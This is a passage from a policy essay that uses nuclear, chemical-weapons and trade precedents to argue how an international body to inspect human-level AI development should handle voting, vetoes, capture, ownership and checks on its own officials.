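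Inspections also depend on the inspected state's consent. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that Iran had not let inspectors return to those sites since the bombing. The agency is also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let it inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

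The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that Iran has a legal duty to grant access (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). Iran's ambassador says that holding his country responsible blames the victim, according to Iranian state media (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). Whoever is right, a government that thinks inspections could help an enemy choose targets has a reason to keep inspectors out. This is a serious problem for the draft superintelligence treaty, which would require states to register their chip clusters but also permit other states to bomb those clusters.

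### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Vermeer argues that AI suits a nuclear-style system only if it poses serious and widespread risks, needs substantial resources, and depends on physical things that inspectors can monitor. Training HLMI would probably meet these conditions at first, because it would need many specialised chips. A finished model would not meet them, because it is a file that people can copy, whereas someone who steals plutonium has to move a dangerous material that sensors can detect.

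The IAEA has for decades treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one weapon, while the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Nuclear work often leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, but training a model leaves no comparable trace outside the computers. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on records that the developer could falsify.

Governments controlled nearly all nuclear work in the 1940s, mainly for military purposes. Private companies lead AI development and sell AI for ordinary uses, so inspections would disrupt far more business. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can retaliate after any attack, but there is no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. A government could therefore be less willing to accept a permanent limit on AI.

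Monitoring AI has two advantages over monitoring nuclear technology. Large data centres are already visible from space, so registering them would reveal less than a survey of Soviet uranium would have in 1946. Computers may also be able to check other computers' work without showing inspectors the model itself. If the checking computers prove reliable, they could ease the conflict between openness and security that Zaidi and Dafoe describe.

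### Voting rules and vetoes

An HLMI body would make three kinds of decision that need different voting rules, but governments often argue about "the veto" as though it were a single power.

Starting an inspection should be the easiest decision to make. Under the chemical weapons treaty, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. No member used this power in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because governments feared retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, by contrast, one Council member can block an inspection. An HLMI body could require some random inspections each year, so that being chosen would not imply an accusation.

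A finding that a state has broken the rules should not require that state's consent. At the World Trade Organization, a dispute panel's ruling takes effect unless one side appeals or every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. An HLMI body could apply the same rule to findings by independent experts. Those experts could stay in office until their successors arrived, to prevent a government from paralysing the panel by blocking appointments, as the United States did with the WTO's appeals body.

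The United States and China would be less likely to give up a veto over *punishment* than over any other decision. Zaidi and Dafoe's account of 1946 suggests that keeping the veto need not ruin the agreement. Once independent experts had confirmed a violation by one power, the other could stop observing the limit without waiting for a vote. That would deter cheating, but it would also give a government that wanted to race a reason to seek a false finding. The experts would therefore need to publish their reasoning and allow a quick appeal.

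### Capture by companies and states

The World Health Organization's handling of the 2009 influenza pandemic is a less clear-cut example of capture than Cihon and colleagues suggest. Journalists reported in 2010 that manufacturers of pandemic drugs had paid some of the experts who helped write the organisation's advice on those drugs. The organisation had also kept the names of its emergency committee members secret. An independent review in 2011 criticised the secrecy but found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the organisation's decisions. Even if nobody captured the organisation, its failure to disclose interests made the accusation hard to dismiss.

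An HLMI inspectorate would be vulnerable to industry influence, because most people who understand the largest training runs work for the companies that carry them out. Inspectors might also hope to get better-paid jobs at those companies later. The body could require staff to publish their financial interests and wait two years before joining a company they had inspected. It would have to pay well enough for people to accept those terms.

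States can also use inspectors for their own purposes. In the 1990s the United States collected intelligence for itself through the UN inspection body looking for Iraq's banned weapons. After press reports revealed this in 1999, Iraq's complaints about spying became much harder to dismiss, and the Security Council replaced the body that year. The draft superintelligence treaty would invite the same complaint, since its technical body would give everything it learned to American and Chinese intelligence services.

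### Whether the body should also build

The authority that Acheson and Lilienthal proposed would have done research and run reactors as well as inspecting them. Such a body would understand the technology it was looking for and could attract leading scientists. Violations would also be easier to recognise, because any dangerous facility outside its control would be illegal.

Experience since then weakens the argument that inspection has to come with ownership. Dozens of countries have run nuclear power stations themselves under IAEA inspection without building weapons. HLMI is a harder case because a single hidden project might cause a catastrophe, but ownership would not help inspectors find it.

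A body that built HLMI itself would also have a conflict of interest. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that it neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress divided its work between two agencies. An HLMI body would have to decide whether its own project was safe, perhaps after spending years and billions of dollars on it. If it stopped rival projects, outsiders could reasonably suspect that it was protecting its lead.

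The greatest danger is that the body could become the only holder of HLMI. If someone captured a body that only inspects, it might ignore violations, leak secrets or make false accusations. These harms would be serious, but other governments would still have their own technology and could leave the agreement. If the body had built HLMI, whoever captured it might control a system that no other government could resist. Spreading its facilities among countries would offer less protection than it did with reactors, because copying one file could be enough to obtain the system.

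A body that only inspects is therefore the safer starting point. It would need some computing power to rerun developers' work and test their models. But it should follow the same training limit as everyone else, and outside inspectors should check that it does. If states later want a joint project, a separate organisation could run it under the inspection body's supervision.

### Designing checks on the body

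The experts who investigate a case should not also rule on it. Inspectors should collect evidence and report it to an independent panel, which would decide whether a state or company has broken the rules, and the political council would then choose the response. The IAEA separates its inspectors from its board, but the board consists of governments, which can vote with their allies and against their rivals even on findings of fact.

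The founding agreement should list the sites and activities that the body may inspect and forbid it to use the information for anything else, such as trade disputes or ordinary policing. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Shared approval is especially important for chips with built-in locks, because whoever controlled the locks could shut down hospitals and banks as well as forbidden training.

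To protect secrets, developers should keep their code and models at their own sites, and the monitoring equipment should send out only the results inspectors need. Experts from rival states could examine the equipment before it is installed. Intelligence agencies should be able to send the body tips about hidden sites but get no confidential inspection data in return. The agencies would lose some useful information, but states would have less reason to treat every inspector as a spy.

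Outside auditors should regularly test the body by setting up mock violations and publishing how many its inspectors miss. Senior officials could serve one fixed term, so that they would not have to please governments to win a second. Members also need a way to remove officials for misconduct, but not simply for being inconvenient. In 2002 the United States led a campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, and members removed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful, but only after he had lost the job. In an HLMI body, a dismissal should therefore take effect only after a tribunal confirms that there are grounds for it. The tribunal should have a short deadline and the power to suspend the official in the meantime.
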